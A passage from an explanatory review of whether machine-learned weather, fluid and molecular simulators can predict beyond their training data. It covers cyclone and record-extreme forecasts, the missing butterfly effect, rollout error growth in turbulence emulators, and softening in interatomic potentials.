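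However, the test may exaggerate the problem in one way. To remove the strong storms, Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two six-hour steps before them. As a result, a tropical storm at 990 hectopascals in the remaining data never drops below 988 in the next 12 hours, however favourable the conditions. A model fitted to these data could learn to predict that storms stop strengthening there. Nobody has cut the real archive in this way, so a storm slightly stronger than any in it might be easier to forecast than the storms removed for the test.

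The training data still included storms in the middle latitudes with similarly low pressure. Sun and colleagues think these storms didn't help the model because wind and pressure are less closely linked there than in the tropics, where winds get much stronger as pressure falls.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. The versions that lacked strong storms from just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the predicted storms had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. These versions were usually less accurate than the one trained on the full data, but for three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well.

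### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, in a region where heavy rain is rare. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that 144 millimetres fell at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. The ERA5 reanalysis gives 60 millimetres in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. The highest such value in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres.

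In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined forecasts of this storm by GraphCast, FuXi and ECMWF's AI model AIFS. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres, so neither can have a hard ceiling at the local record. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 millimetres.

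A model might manage this by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai, or by learning from storms of similar strength in other places, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They found many storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with similar dynamics and as much rain or more. They also found that distant parts of the input map affected both GraphCast's and AIFS's predictions for Dubai. These results and a fine-tuning experiment favour translocation, and Sun and colleagues found no evidence of extrapolation. But retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the storms elsewhere would have taken too much compute, so the evidence is weaker than it is for cyclones.

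Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each grid cell and month, but a global model learns from all cells and months together. A temperature that breaks the January record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere or in March. Many of their records may therefore not have required extrapolation. A model can still fail on such a record for other reasons, as FuXi possibly did in Dubai.

### Forecasts made of many samples

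Newer AI models produce an ensemble of sampled forecasts instead of one average. If five of 50 samples exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a new record is 10%, even if the ensemble's average is well below the old record.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, with ECMWF's physics ensemble, IFS-ENS. They tested forecasts of temperature and wind over land in 2022, with records defined from 1979 to 2021. Their main score ignores differences below the record. If the record is 40 degrees, a forecast or outcome of 35 counts as 40. A forecast therefore loses points only for underestimating or overestimating a record that happens, or for assigning probability to one that doesn't. The score includes every case, so cases aren't selected by outcome.

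In forecasts two days ahead, the AI models scored 18.0–34.4% better than IFS-ENS for heat records and 33.7–40.6% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 1.9–10.1% for heat and 8.9–16.8% for cold. Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the record, based on the year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes. At this threshold, the two-day advantage for heat grew to 55.1–61.7%.

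That growth doesn't show that the AI models predicted the worst heat well, even though it looks like evidence against a ceiling. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from cases where no such extreme occurred, because IFS-ENS gave these extremes about eight times the probability their frequency justified. Three of the four AI models scored worse than IFS-ENS on the 28 cases themselves. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the records come from ERA5, which may penalise IFS-ENS because its model climate differs from ERA5's.

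The cold results are stronger evidence. Two days ahead, all four AI models had smaller errors than IFS-ENS on the 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record. WeatherNext 2's average error on the part of the scale beyond the threshold was roughly half that of IFS-ENS, at 0.38 degrees compared with 0.74. Neighbouring cells may belong to one cold spell here too, but a model that couldn't predict temperatures colder than the record should have done badly on these cases.

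For wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the models beat IFS-ENS by about 16 to 19%, while GenCast-mini did 29.1% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also fell slightly behind IFS-ENS. WeatherNext 2 overestimated the probability of these extreme winds by a factor of about five, so its errors there did not come from an inability to produce values beyond the record.

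The results again depended on the choice of reference. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the forecasts against the HRES analysis, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the heat record itself but mostly regained an advantage further above it. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on HRES analyses, still did better than IFS-ENS.

For a more neutral reference, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. Neither ERA5 nor the HRES analysis is fully independent of these readings, but the AI models had not trained on them directly. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than IFS-ENS at predicting whether a station would set a heat record, and an operational version of GenCast was 7% better. At three and a half days, which falls at a time of day when the physics forecasts do relatively worse,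 the advantages were 19% and 16%. About half of the station records were still hotter than every sample from the AI models, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS.

The contrast in misses was larger when the forecasts were scored against the HRES analysis instead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were above all 50 physics runs, while 9–21% were above all the AI models' runs. Statistically recalibrating the physics ensemble reduced its misses by about as much as using the AI models did, so many of those misses were not due to unforeseeable weather.

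The two studies report opposite errors for the physics ensemble, IFS-ENS. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred nearly one and a half times as often as the ensemble implied, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too much extreme heat. Both may be right, because the first result concerns any value beyond the record in the HRES analysis and the second concerns values far beyond the record in ERA5. It would be risky to call either error a property of the physics model without naming the reference dataset.

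### What remains of the ceiling

Cyclones are the hardest case for the newer models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 of them. Tracks could be compared for 41 of the storms from 2025, and WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities than IFS-ENS for the storm's position in about 90% of these, while GenCast did so in 78%. But both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, whereas IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis on average.

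Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind from each sample before averaging, so averaging different futures doesn't explain the weak winds. They also compared all the models on the same storms, so selection alone can't explain why the AI models did worse than IFS-ENS.

The most likely source of the weak winds is the training data. Cyclones in ERA5 are weaker than real ones, and the AI models' storms were about as strong as those in ERA5, even though developers had fine-tuned both models on the stronger storms in the HRES analysis. Wind and pressure were almost as closely related in the models' storms as in the reference, with a rank correlation of −0.83 or −0.84 against −0.88. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ERA5 caused the weak winds. If it did, someone who knew how ERA5 represents cyclones could have predicted the direction of the error, and the same error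 would also affect storms no stronger than those in the archive.

Some models can produce storms beyond anything in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates rainfall sequences. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm windows from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, and defined "extreme" by combining duration with peak intensity. They then gave the model the opening rainfall of each removed storm, along with a general instruction to generate an extreme storm, and produced 32 versions of each. Many reached well into the removed range. This is a counterexample to the claim that no model can exceed the extremes in its training data, but the test is easier than Sun and colleagues' cyclone test because a removed storm could combine a duration and an intensity that the model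 had already seen in separate storms.

Researchers still disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics models are still better at forecasting record-breaking events and the intensity of the strongest ones. But almost all the tests on record-breaking events that they found used AI models that forecast an average, and their formal review excluded preprints. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls the tendency of AI models to do worse on unprecedented extremes a "fundamental limitation".

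That claim is too strong for local records of heat and cold. Averaging, selecting events by their outcome and the choice of reference can account for much of the underprediction that Zhang and colleagues found. Models that sample possible futures also forecast such records at least as well as the physics ensemble in most of the comparisons. The evidence on wind records is less settled. The clearest failure to extrapolate is still that of FourCastNet on cyclones stronger than any in its training data, from any ocean.

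Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such limits, and they suggest more experiments that retrain models on data without the extremes. Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment on a model that makes a single forecast from each starting point. Repeating it with a model that samples possible futures would show whether the samples also stop near the strongest storm in the training data or sometimes exceed it.

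## Missing small scales in weather and fluid simulators

Small and fast motions are missing from every frame of the training data, whereas the cyclone experiment removed only a few rare storms. ERA5's grid spacing of about 31 kilometres is too coarse to capture a single thundercloud, and AI weather models usually learn from it in steps of 6 to 24 hours. In the experiments that come closest to restoring this detail, the models forecast worse.

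### The butterfly effect

Forecasters can estimate how far ahead to trust a forecast by watching how fast the runs in an ensemble drift apart. In a simple chaotic system, a small difference grows at the same rate whatever its size. If it doubles every two days, halving the error in the first measurement always adds two days of useful forecast, so with good enough instruments people could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

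In the atmosphere, each halving of the initial error seems to add less forecast time than the one before, because smaller disturbances grow faster. A tiny error grows quickly inside thunderclouds, then spreads to the weather around them, and only later reaches the large patterns on a weather map. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together never add more than four days. This faster growth of smaller errors is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, however good the instruments are.

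Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that an AI weather model lacked the butterfly effect. To find the cause, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*) started groups of 16 runs from almost identical conditions and measured how fast the winds diverged. In physics models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI models with the usual 24-hour step, small and large differences grew at about the same steady rate. These AI models are still chaotic, but only in the way that a simple chaotic system is. Anyone who uses one to estimate the benefit of better weather instruments should expect to overestimate it.

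AI models built to produce ensembles do somewhat better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics ensemble, using forecasts from a single date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between runs shifted from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. But NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics model with learned parts, began with far too little spread at scales of about 400 kilometres and never caught up. The other three already had about as much spread at those scales as the physics ensemble at their first output, so it's hard to tell from this comparison how a tiny error would develop in them.

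### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also swapped the inputs and outputs in the same pairs of weather maps and trained a network to predict the previous day's weather. They call this backcasting, and it ought to fail.

The reason it ought to fail is easiest to see with heat. A metal rod with a hot patch cools to an even temperature, and nobody can work out from the even rod where the patch was. A ripple of temperature with wavenumber $k$ (the finer the ripple, the larger the $k$) shrinks over time as

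$$e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the material conducts heat. If one ripple halves in an hour, a ripple four times finer shrinks by a factor of $2^{16}$, or about 65,000. A simulation run backward therefore multiplies any measurement error at that finer scale by 65,000 in an hour. Air also mixes and loses energy to friction, so physics simulations of it blow up when they run backward.

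The network remained stable and, on ERA5, predicted the past usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecast model. A prediction counted as useful if its departures from normal weather, in a map of pressure about halfway up the atmosphere, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures.

A physics simulation run backward has to reconstruct the fine ripples, but the network was never given any. It only estimates the most plausible coarse map for the day before, based on training with maps that really occurred. Coarse-graining removes the scales at which most of the irreversible mixing happens, so what remains is closer to reversible, though not fully. This fits with the past being harder to predict than the future. The gap between the two was generally larger in the tropics, where irreversible processes such as the release of heat in clouds are stronger.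 Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the network only appears to break the second law of thermodynamics.

### Putting the detail back

To test whether the missing detail was responsible, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere small enough for a network to learn from complete data. In the version they used, eight slow variables sit in a ring, and each is coupled to 32 fast ones. With their settings, a slow variable $u_k$ changes at the rate

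$$20 - u_k + u_{k-1}(u_{k+1}-u_{k-2}) - \sum_{j=1}^{32} v_{k,j}$$

where $v_{k,1}$ to $v_{k,32}$ are its fast variables. The 20 is a constant push, the next term damps disturbances, and the product carries them around the ring. The fast variables have equations of their own, but they affect $u_k$ only through their sum. A network that receives only the slow variables can therefore learn what the sum usually is in a given situation, without having to follow 256 fast variables.

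Twelve networks shared the same architecture and squared-error loss. Six learned to forecast and six to backcast. Their training data contained either the slow variables alone or all the variables, recorded at every solver step, every fifth step or every tenth step. Ten solver steps correspond to about six hours of weather.

The networks trained only on the slow variables, recorded every tenth step, behaved like the AI weather models. They forecast well, could predict the past, and lacked the butterfly effect. In the networks trained on complete data, tiny differences grew fast and predictions of the past blew up, as in the true equations. These networks' forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse.

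The likely reason is that a network that includes the fast variables must also predict them, and its errors in them soon spread to the slow variables. In the true equations, a tiny error in the slow variables grew about eight times as fast as in the network trained on the coarsest data. The network trained on complete data reproduced the true growth rate fairly well.

Averaging does not explain the missing butterfly effect, though it accounted for much of the shortfall in forecasts of record heat. All twelve networks minimised squared error, which favours averaging, yet those with complete or nearly complete data still showed rapid error growth. Diffusion models, which don't average, also lack the effect when trained on coarse data.

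Some of the extra error behind the sevenfold figure may come simply from taking more steps. To forecast 4.5 days ahead, the network with the coarsest data takes 18 steps and the one with complete data takes 180, and each step adds error. But taking more steps isn't enough to bring back the butterfly effect, because networks that received only the slow variables at every solver step mostly still lacked it.

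The same problem, ordinary build-up of error, is more serious in the test on real weather. Pangu-Weather's developers released four separately trained networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. Small differences also grew faster with the shorter step, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones. But the 24-hour network takes nine steps to forecast nine days, while the 1-hour network takes 48 steps to forecast two, so the build-up of error could explain much of the drop.

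The 1-hour network also behaves unphysically near the poles and produces more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues left out latitudes beyond 60 degrees when measuring the growth, and they don't claim the growth is the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 result is better evidence that missing detail is the cause.

If they are right, losing small-scale detail helps a model forecast large weather patterns several days ahead, because the model learns the average effect of the small scales without their fast-growing errors. But the same loss also makes the model predict incorrectly how fast a small error will spread, which matters for ensembles that rely on small changes to the starting conditions. The problem may be worse in models that simulate the climate over decades, which often learn from even coarser data. Whether a world model leaves out too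 much depends on which of its predictions are used.

### How errors compound in a rollout

Each step of a rollout does two things to the error. It adds a fresh one, and it multiplies the error already present by some factor. If every fresh error has size $\varepsilon$ and points the same way, and the factor is always $\lambda$, then the error after $n$ steps is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{n-1})$$

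Suppose the garden program adds one centimetre of fresh error to the ball's position in every frame. If λ is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 centimetres. After 50 frames, it reaches 50 centimetres if λ is 1 and more than 11 metres if λ is 1.1. Over a long rollout, a small change in λ can matter much more than halving the fresh error.

In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured this factor for learned simulators of turbulence. They trained a 28-million-parameter network to copy a physics simulation of a stirred fluid in a box, on a grid with 128 points along each side. The physics simulation resolves even the smallest eddies, so missing detail in the training data did not cause the failures they found.

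The smallest eddies barely affect the loss, however. If they hold a thousandth of the flow's energy, getting them completely wrong adds no more to the loss than an error of about 3% in the large eddies. Dai and colleagues trained a network whose error near the smallest scales reached 304% of the true signal. They found that this error distorts the statistics of a long rollout but has little to do with when the rollout fails.

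The rollouts failed in three ways. In a blow-up, the energy climbs far above any level the real flow reaches. In a freeze, the energy looks normal but the simulated flow stops changing. In statistical drift, the flow keeps moving with a plausible energy, but its statistics are wrong. One drifting rollout had twenty times the correct enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is swirling.

The basic network lasted a median of 21 steps, about the time a large eddy takes to turn over. Chaos can't explain such an early failure. In the physics simulation, a small difference takes slightly longer than that to grow by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, an initial error of 5% would have grown to about 14%, but in a blow-up the energy had already grown more than sevenfold.

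To find the extra growth, Dai and colleagues changed a flow state by 0.1% and measured how much the difference grew or shrank after one step. In the physics simulation, a random fine-grained change shrank to 0.417 times its original size, and even the fastest-growing change they found grew only by a factor of 1.036. In the network, the fastest-growing change grew by a factor of 2.86. At those rates, an error would grow over five steps by a fifth in the physics simulation and about 190-fold in the network. A real error won't follow the fastest-growing direction at every step, so these figures exaggerate the contrast, but most of the growth comes from the network, not the fluid.

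They trace it to the limited coverage of the training data. A turbulent flow that has settled down visits only certain states, which together make up its attractor, and every training example lies on that attractor. Once the network makes a slightly wrong prediction, its next input lies off the attractor, where no example constrains its response.

### Which next frame to train on

An obvious remedy is to also train the model on slightly wrong states. Whether this works depends a lot on which next frame the model is trained to predict from each one.

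Suppose a rollout puts the garden ball 20 centimetres too far left. Several common training methods would pair this frame with the next frame of the original film, where the ball is in the correct position. The program would then have to learn that balls jump 20 centimetres to the right between frames. The alternative is to film a real ball thrown 20 centimetres further left. It continues along a nearby path, so the program learns how balls move from that position.

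In symbols, let $S$ be one step of the physics simulation, $x$ the original state and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. The correct next state is $S(\tilde{x})$. Keeping the original label means training on $S(x)$ instead, so the label is wrong by

$$S(\tilde{x}) - S(x)$$

If the alteration is fine-grained random noise, the fluid removes more than half of it in one step, so the label is nearly right. But the network's own errors are mostly in the large eddies, where 94% of such an error remains after one step. The label is then wrong by almost as much as the error the network is supposed to learn to handle.

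Dai and colleagues call their alternative off-attractor supervision. They collected altered states by taking them from the network's own rollouts, by searching for small changes that make the network go wrong, and by disturbing ordinary states in directions that the fluid amplifies or damps. The physics simulation then computed the true future of each state. The final network's training data included only 242 of these examples alongside the ordinary data.

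| Training method | Next frame used for altered states | Median steps before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-step training | No altered states | 21 |
| Adding random noise to inputs | Original | 29 |
| Using the network's own one-step output as input | Original | 24 |
| Training through four-step rollouts | Original | 89 |
| Off-attractor supervision | The state's own | 721 |

Extra data don't explain the gain. When Dai and colleagues added a similar number of new frames from ordinary simulations instead, the network lasted 47 steps. The choice of altered states matters too. A network given only states from its own rollouts kept its energy in a normal range for 674 steps but froze at step 86.

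The methods in the table differ in both their altered states and their labels, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the labels. The rollout that drifted to twenty times the correct enstrophy is more direct evidence, because its network had trained on off-attractor states with the original labels.

The improved network still doesn't reproduce the fluid accurately. Late in the first 200 steps, its enstrophy was 7.4 times the correct value, compared with 932 times for ordinary training. On a Fourier neural operator, a network that works partly with waves instead of grid points, the method only raised the time before failure from 17 steps to 35, and the rollouts still froze. All the tests used one kind of flow at fairly low levels of turbulence.

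### How general the problem is

*TURTLES* (Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï et al., 2026) tested four learned simulators on the turbulent wakes behind cylinders of different shapes. On its error scale, a score of 1 is no better than predicting each frame's average at every point. Two of the models, CALM-PDE and UPT, had similar errors on the next frame, 0.07 and 0.09. But over the last hundred steps of a 399-step rollout, CALM-PDE's error averaged 0.79 and UPT's averaged 5.12.

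The other two models ended with errors above 30, but they were already worse than the frame average on their first prediction, so they add little evidence about compounding. CALM-PDE stayed stable without special training on altered states, which suggests that errors don't inevitably grow out of control during a rollout, even in 3D turbulence.

Flows with chemical reactions seem harder. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a dozen kinds of model on eleven cases in the REALM benchmark, including flames, rocket engines and detonations. Errors grew much faster in three dimensions than in two, and irregular grids made them worse. For a 3D rocket flame, most models' errors were almost as large as the signal within a few steps. But the 3D cases may be harder partly because they come with less data. Two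 of them had 16 and 8 simulations, while two of the 2D cases had 36 and 30.

Simple flows are easier to predict accurately. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, trained a fairly plain network on five kinds of 2D system, using at most 100 simulations for each. The network stayed reasonably accurate over 100-step rollouts, even from moderately unfamiliar starting conditions. Some of these systems, such as diffusion, smooth out disturbances, which probably helps.

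The usual scores can miss these failures. In REALM, several models' predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with a simulated detonation but got the changing size of the cells in its front wrong, and that size matters for understanding how the detonation burns. Platenburg and colleagues found that repeating the first frame of a wake at every step matched the average energy at each scale reasonably well, so a frozen rollout could pass a test based on that measure.

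### A copy that beats the original

All these tests measure error against a physics simulation, but physics simulations have errors too. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) proved that a network trained only on a poor simulation can sometimes be more accurate than that simulation.

In one of the equations they study, a wave should move without changing its height. The implicit upwind scheme, a standard solver, wrongly flattens the wave, and flattens short waves most. For waves that should move exactly one grid cell per step, a short calculation shows that a wave 12 cells long keeps 81% of its height in each step and a wave 4 cells long keeps 45%.

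A very simple model might predict the next value in each cell as a weighted sum of the cell's own value and its upstream neighbour's. If it learns only from the solver's 12-cell waves, the best weights are about 0.17 and 0.65, and it copies the solver's error on those waves exactly. But on the 4-cell wave it keeps 67% of the height, which is closer to the true 100% than the solver's 45%. The two weights aren't flexible enough to copy how the solver's error changes with wavelength, which in this case reduces the model's error.

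The same model does worse than the solver on very long waves. It removes about 17% of their height at every step, while the solver hardly flattens them. For the Poisson equation, by contrast, Koehler and Thuerey found that the advantage extends mostly to waves longer than those used in training.

Similar effects appeared in neural networks. In one test, a network learned the Burgers equation, which describes how smooth waves steepen into shocks, from a solver that moves shocks at the wrong speed. The network trained only on the early frames, while the waves were still smooth and the solver's errors were smaller. For a while, its rollouts moved shocks more accurately than the solver did.

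Koehler and Thuerey don't expect this to happen in every case. The solver has to be inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement, and the gain depends on the network, the starting conditions and the length of the rollout. They also cite work in which networks learned a simulation's flaws. But their result shows that a learned simulator doesn't have to reproduce a known error in its training data, and that scoring it against the same solver could count its improvements as errors.

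### What an insider could have foreseen

Someone who knew only the training data and the loss could have predicted that tiny errors would grow too slowly in a weather model without small scales, and that a model trained on squared error would reproduce the smallest eddies badly.

Another foreseeable error is the loss of oscillations whose timing is uncertain. The average of a wave over every possible timing is a flat line, so a model can lower its expected squared error by removing the wave.

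In *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, Winkler and Stoll (2026) found this kind of damping in the wake of a cylinder, where vortices peel off alternating sides. Models that predicted each moment directly, or the whole sequence at once, almost eliminated the oscillation. A model that moved forward step by step kept 90% of the oscillation's power, possibly because the timing is much less uncertain over a single step. But predicting the whole sequence at once worked best for a thin film of polishing fluid that follows the moving surfaces around it. Someone who knew how each flow behaves might have guessed both results.

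It is harder to predict whether a model will have too much or too little small-scale energy. Many of the models in REALM smoothed out fine structure, but Transolver++ produced far too much of it in the TURTLES tests. Chen and colleagues compared weather models and found too little energy at intermediate scales in NeuralGCM-ENS, but too much at small scales in AIFS-ENS and GenCast. They link the excess to random noise that these two models add independently at each point, so knowing a model's design in detail may help predict which error it will make.

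The data and the loss also don't determine how a rollout will fail. Dai and colleagues tested networks trained on the same turbulence, and one blew up while another froze. Knowing where the fluid is unstable wouldn't have helped predict these failures either, because the changes that grew fastest in the networks were almost unrelated to those that grew fastest in the physics simulation.

Accuracy on the next frame did not predict how long a network would last. The network that lasted 721 steps had the worst one-step error of all the versions with its architecture, 1.7 times that of the network that lasted 21. The growth of the worst small change was a much better predictor. Across seven networks, its rank correlation with the time before the energy left its normal range was −0.93, and every network in which that change more than doubled in one step failed within 76 steps. Dai and colleagues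 acknowledge that seven networks are too few to establish a rule. But engineers with the trained network can measure this growth before they run a long rollout.

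## Molecular simulators trained mostly on stable structures

Learned simulators of solid materials have failed more consistently than the turbulence networks did. Several models from different groups made the same error in the same direction, most likely because of their training data.

### Energy, force and stiffness

The potential energy surface of a material gives the energy of every possible arrangement of its atoms. It resembles a landscape in which stable arrangements lie at the bottoms of valleys, and atoms must cross a pass to get from one valley to another. The downhill slope gives the force on the atoms, and the curvature of a valley determines how fast they vibrate in it.

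For one atom on a spring, at distance $x$ from its resting place,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad F = -\frac{dE}{dx} = -kx, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{k/m}$$

where $k$ is the curvature, $m$ the mass and $\omega$ the vibration frequency. Suppose $k$ is 10 electronvolts (eV) per square ångström, an ångström being a ten-billionth of a metre. At 0.2 ångströms, the energy is 0.2 eV and the force is 2 eV per ångström. A model that learns a $k$ of 8 makes both 20% too small and the frequency about 11% too low. But at 0.01 ångströms its force is wrong by only 0.02, so data from the valley floor barely penalise the mistake.

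Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT is slow, so they train simulators called interatomic potentials to copy its energies and forces. Many of the "universal" potentials, which cover most of the periodic table, learned from MPtrj, a set of 1.58 million atomic arrangements recorded while DFT calculations moved atoms downhill in energy to a stable structure. Most of the examples therefore lie near the bottom of an energy valley.

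### Softening

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on atomic arrangements unlike those in their training data. These included 147 crystal surfaces, about 130 defects such as missing atoms, mixtures of calcium and magnesium oxide, and magnesium ions moving through crystals. All three models mostly underpredicted the energies. They also underpredicted the highest vibration frequency in more than 90% of 229 materials. Deng and colleagues call this pattern softening because the predicted energy rises too slowly as atoms move away from a stable arrangement.

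To measure this softening, they simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin, took ten arrangements from each, and plotted the predicted forces against DFT's. A slope of 1 would mean no softening. For each of the three models, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds.

However, a slope below 1 does not prove a bias. The ideal forecaster in the earlier worked example would have a slope of one half, since her forecasts averaged half the actual outcome. Scaling up an ideal forecast makes it less accurate, but scaling up CHGNet's forces made them more accurate, which shows that they were too weak. Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's energies for one lithium compound by a single number, which they fitted to one extra high-energy arrangement. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, which implies a multiplier of about 1.12, and the average force error on other arrangements of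 that compound fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström.

Adding the single data point corrected most of the slope but reduced the average error by only about 13%. Deng and colleagues estimate that a perfect rescaling would remove about 15% of the error across the 1,000 compounds. Adjusting all of CHGNet's parameters on ten arrangements of the lithium compound lowered its error further, to 0.125. Softening was therefore easy to correct, but most of the force error had other causes.

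The spring example explains why a model trained near the energy minimum might get the curvature wrong, but not why it should underestimate the curvature. Deng and colleagues argue that the models learned mainly from small energies and forces, and so predict values that are too small where the true ones are large. This is plausible, but the paper's tests did not check it by varying the training data.

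### What a low barrier does to a reaction rate

Softening matters most when atoms cross a pass. The height of the pass above the valley is called the barrier, and the rate of crossing is roughly proportional to the Boltzmann factor

$$e^{-E_b/k_BT}$$

where $E_b$ is the barrier, $T$ the temperature and $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, $k_BT$ is 0.0259 eV. If the true barrier is 1.0 eV and a model predicts 0.8, the reaction looks too fast by a factor of

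$$e^{0.2/0.0259} \approx 2{,}300$$

At 1,000 kelvin, the same error makes the reaction only about ten times too fast. A model that passes a test in a high-temperature simulation may therefore be useless at room temperature.

The formula is nonlinear, as in the earlier example of wind on a bridge, so barrier errors that average to zero would still bias the predicted rates. If a model were 0.2 eV too low on half of the barriers and 0.2 eV too high on the other half, its predicted rates would be over 1,000 times too high on average.

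Deng and colleagues tested three models on 470 migration paths of magnesium ions. The average error in the energy barrier was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. At room temperature, an error of 0.30 eV changes the predicted hopping rate by a factor of about 110,000. Guo, Gui and Wang (2026), in *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?*, found that M3GNet and CHGNet made lithium and sodium ions move too fast in simulations of battery materials, as expected when barriers are too low.

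### Broader training data

If a shortage of high-energy arrangements causes softening, adding them should reduce it. Meta's OMat24 dataset, first released in 2024, makes it possible to test this. Its developers displaced atoms at random, ran short simulations at up to 3,000 kelvin, and used DFT to label 118 million arrangements.

Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, measured softening separately in energies, forces and vibration frequencies. Models trained only on OMat24 showed less softening in all three than models with the same architecture that were trained on MPtrj or fine-tuned on similar data. One of the models, eSEN, no longer underpredicted vibration frequencies.

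Developers often fine-tune these models on MPtrj and a similar dataset, because OMat24's DFT settings differ slightly from those of Matbench Discovery, a popular leaderboard. This fine-tuning brought back some of the softening. The fine-tuned eSEN set the leaderboard's best score at the time for identifying stable materials, but it underpredicted vibration frequencies more than a version trained on MPtrj alone.

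Adding near-stable examples made the softening worse again, which is good evidence that such data contribute to it. The earlier improvement could have come from having more data, since OMat24's training set is over 60 times the size of MPtrj, but dataset size can't explain the later worsening.

Other changes help too. Guo and colleagues measured MACE's average error on lithium and sodium barriers as its training data grew. The error was 0.312 eV with MPtrj alone. It fell to 0.148 eV with the addition of sAlex, another large set drawn mostly from calculations of stable structures, and to 0.089 eV with the addition of OMat24. More than half of the improvement came before OMat24's high-energy data was added. Architecture also mattered, as two generations of the Orb model trained on the same data had errors of 0.348 eV and 0.075–0.111 eV.

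Newer models are much better at predicting barriers, but most of the eleven potentials that *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared with DFT still tended to underestimate them. Across 154 ion migration paths, GRACE, UMA and Orb had average errors of about 0.05 eV, while the worst model, a version of M3GNet, had an average error of 0.17 eV. At room temperature, those errors change the predicted hopping rate by factors of about 7 and 700. The worst model had trained on MatPES, a dataset that also includes many high-energy arrangements, but it did no better than the original M3GNet, so broader data evidently don't help every model on every task.

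Scores also depend heavily on which barriers are tested. *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions* (2025) reports an error of 0.336 eV for Orb-v3, the newer of the two Orb generations, although a few extreme outliers affected the paper's averages.

### Correcting a soft model with its own simulations

To correct a potential for a particular material, engineers often run a simulation with the uncorrected potential, label some of the resulting atomic arrangements with DFT, and train on those. But a potential that is too soft lets bonds stretch too easily, so the arrangements it generates may not resemble those in the real material.

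In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) tested this with a version of MACE, which was trained on solid crystals, and a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid containing dissolved metal ions. In one procedure, the original model generated all 50 fine-tuning examples. In the other, they fine-tuned the model after about every ten examples and used the improved version to generate the next batch.

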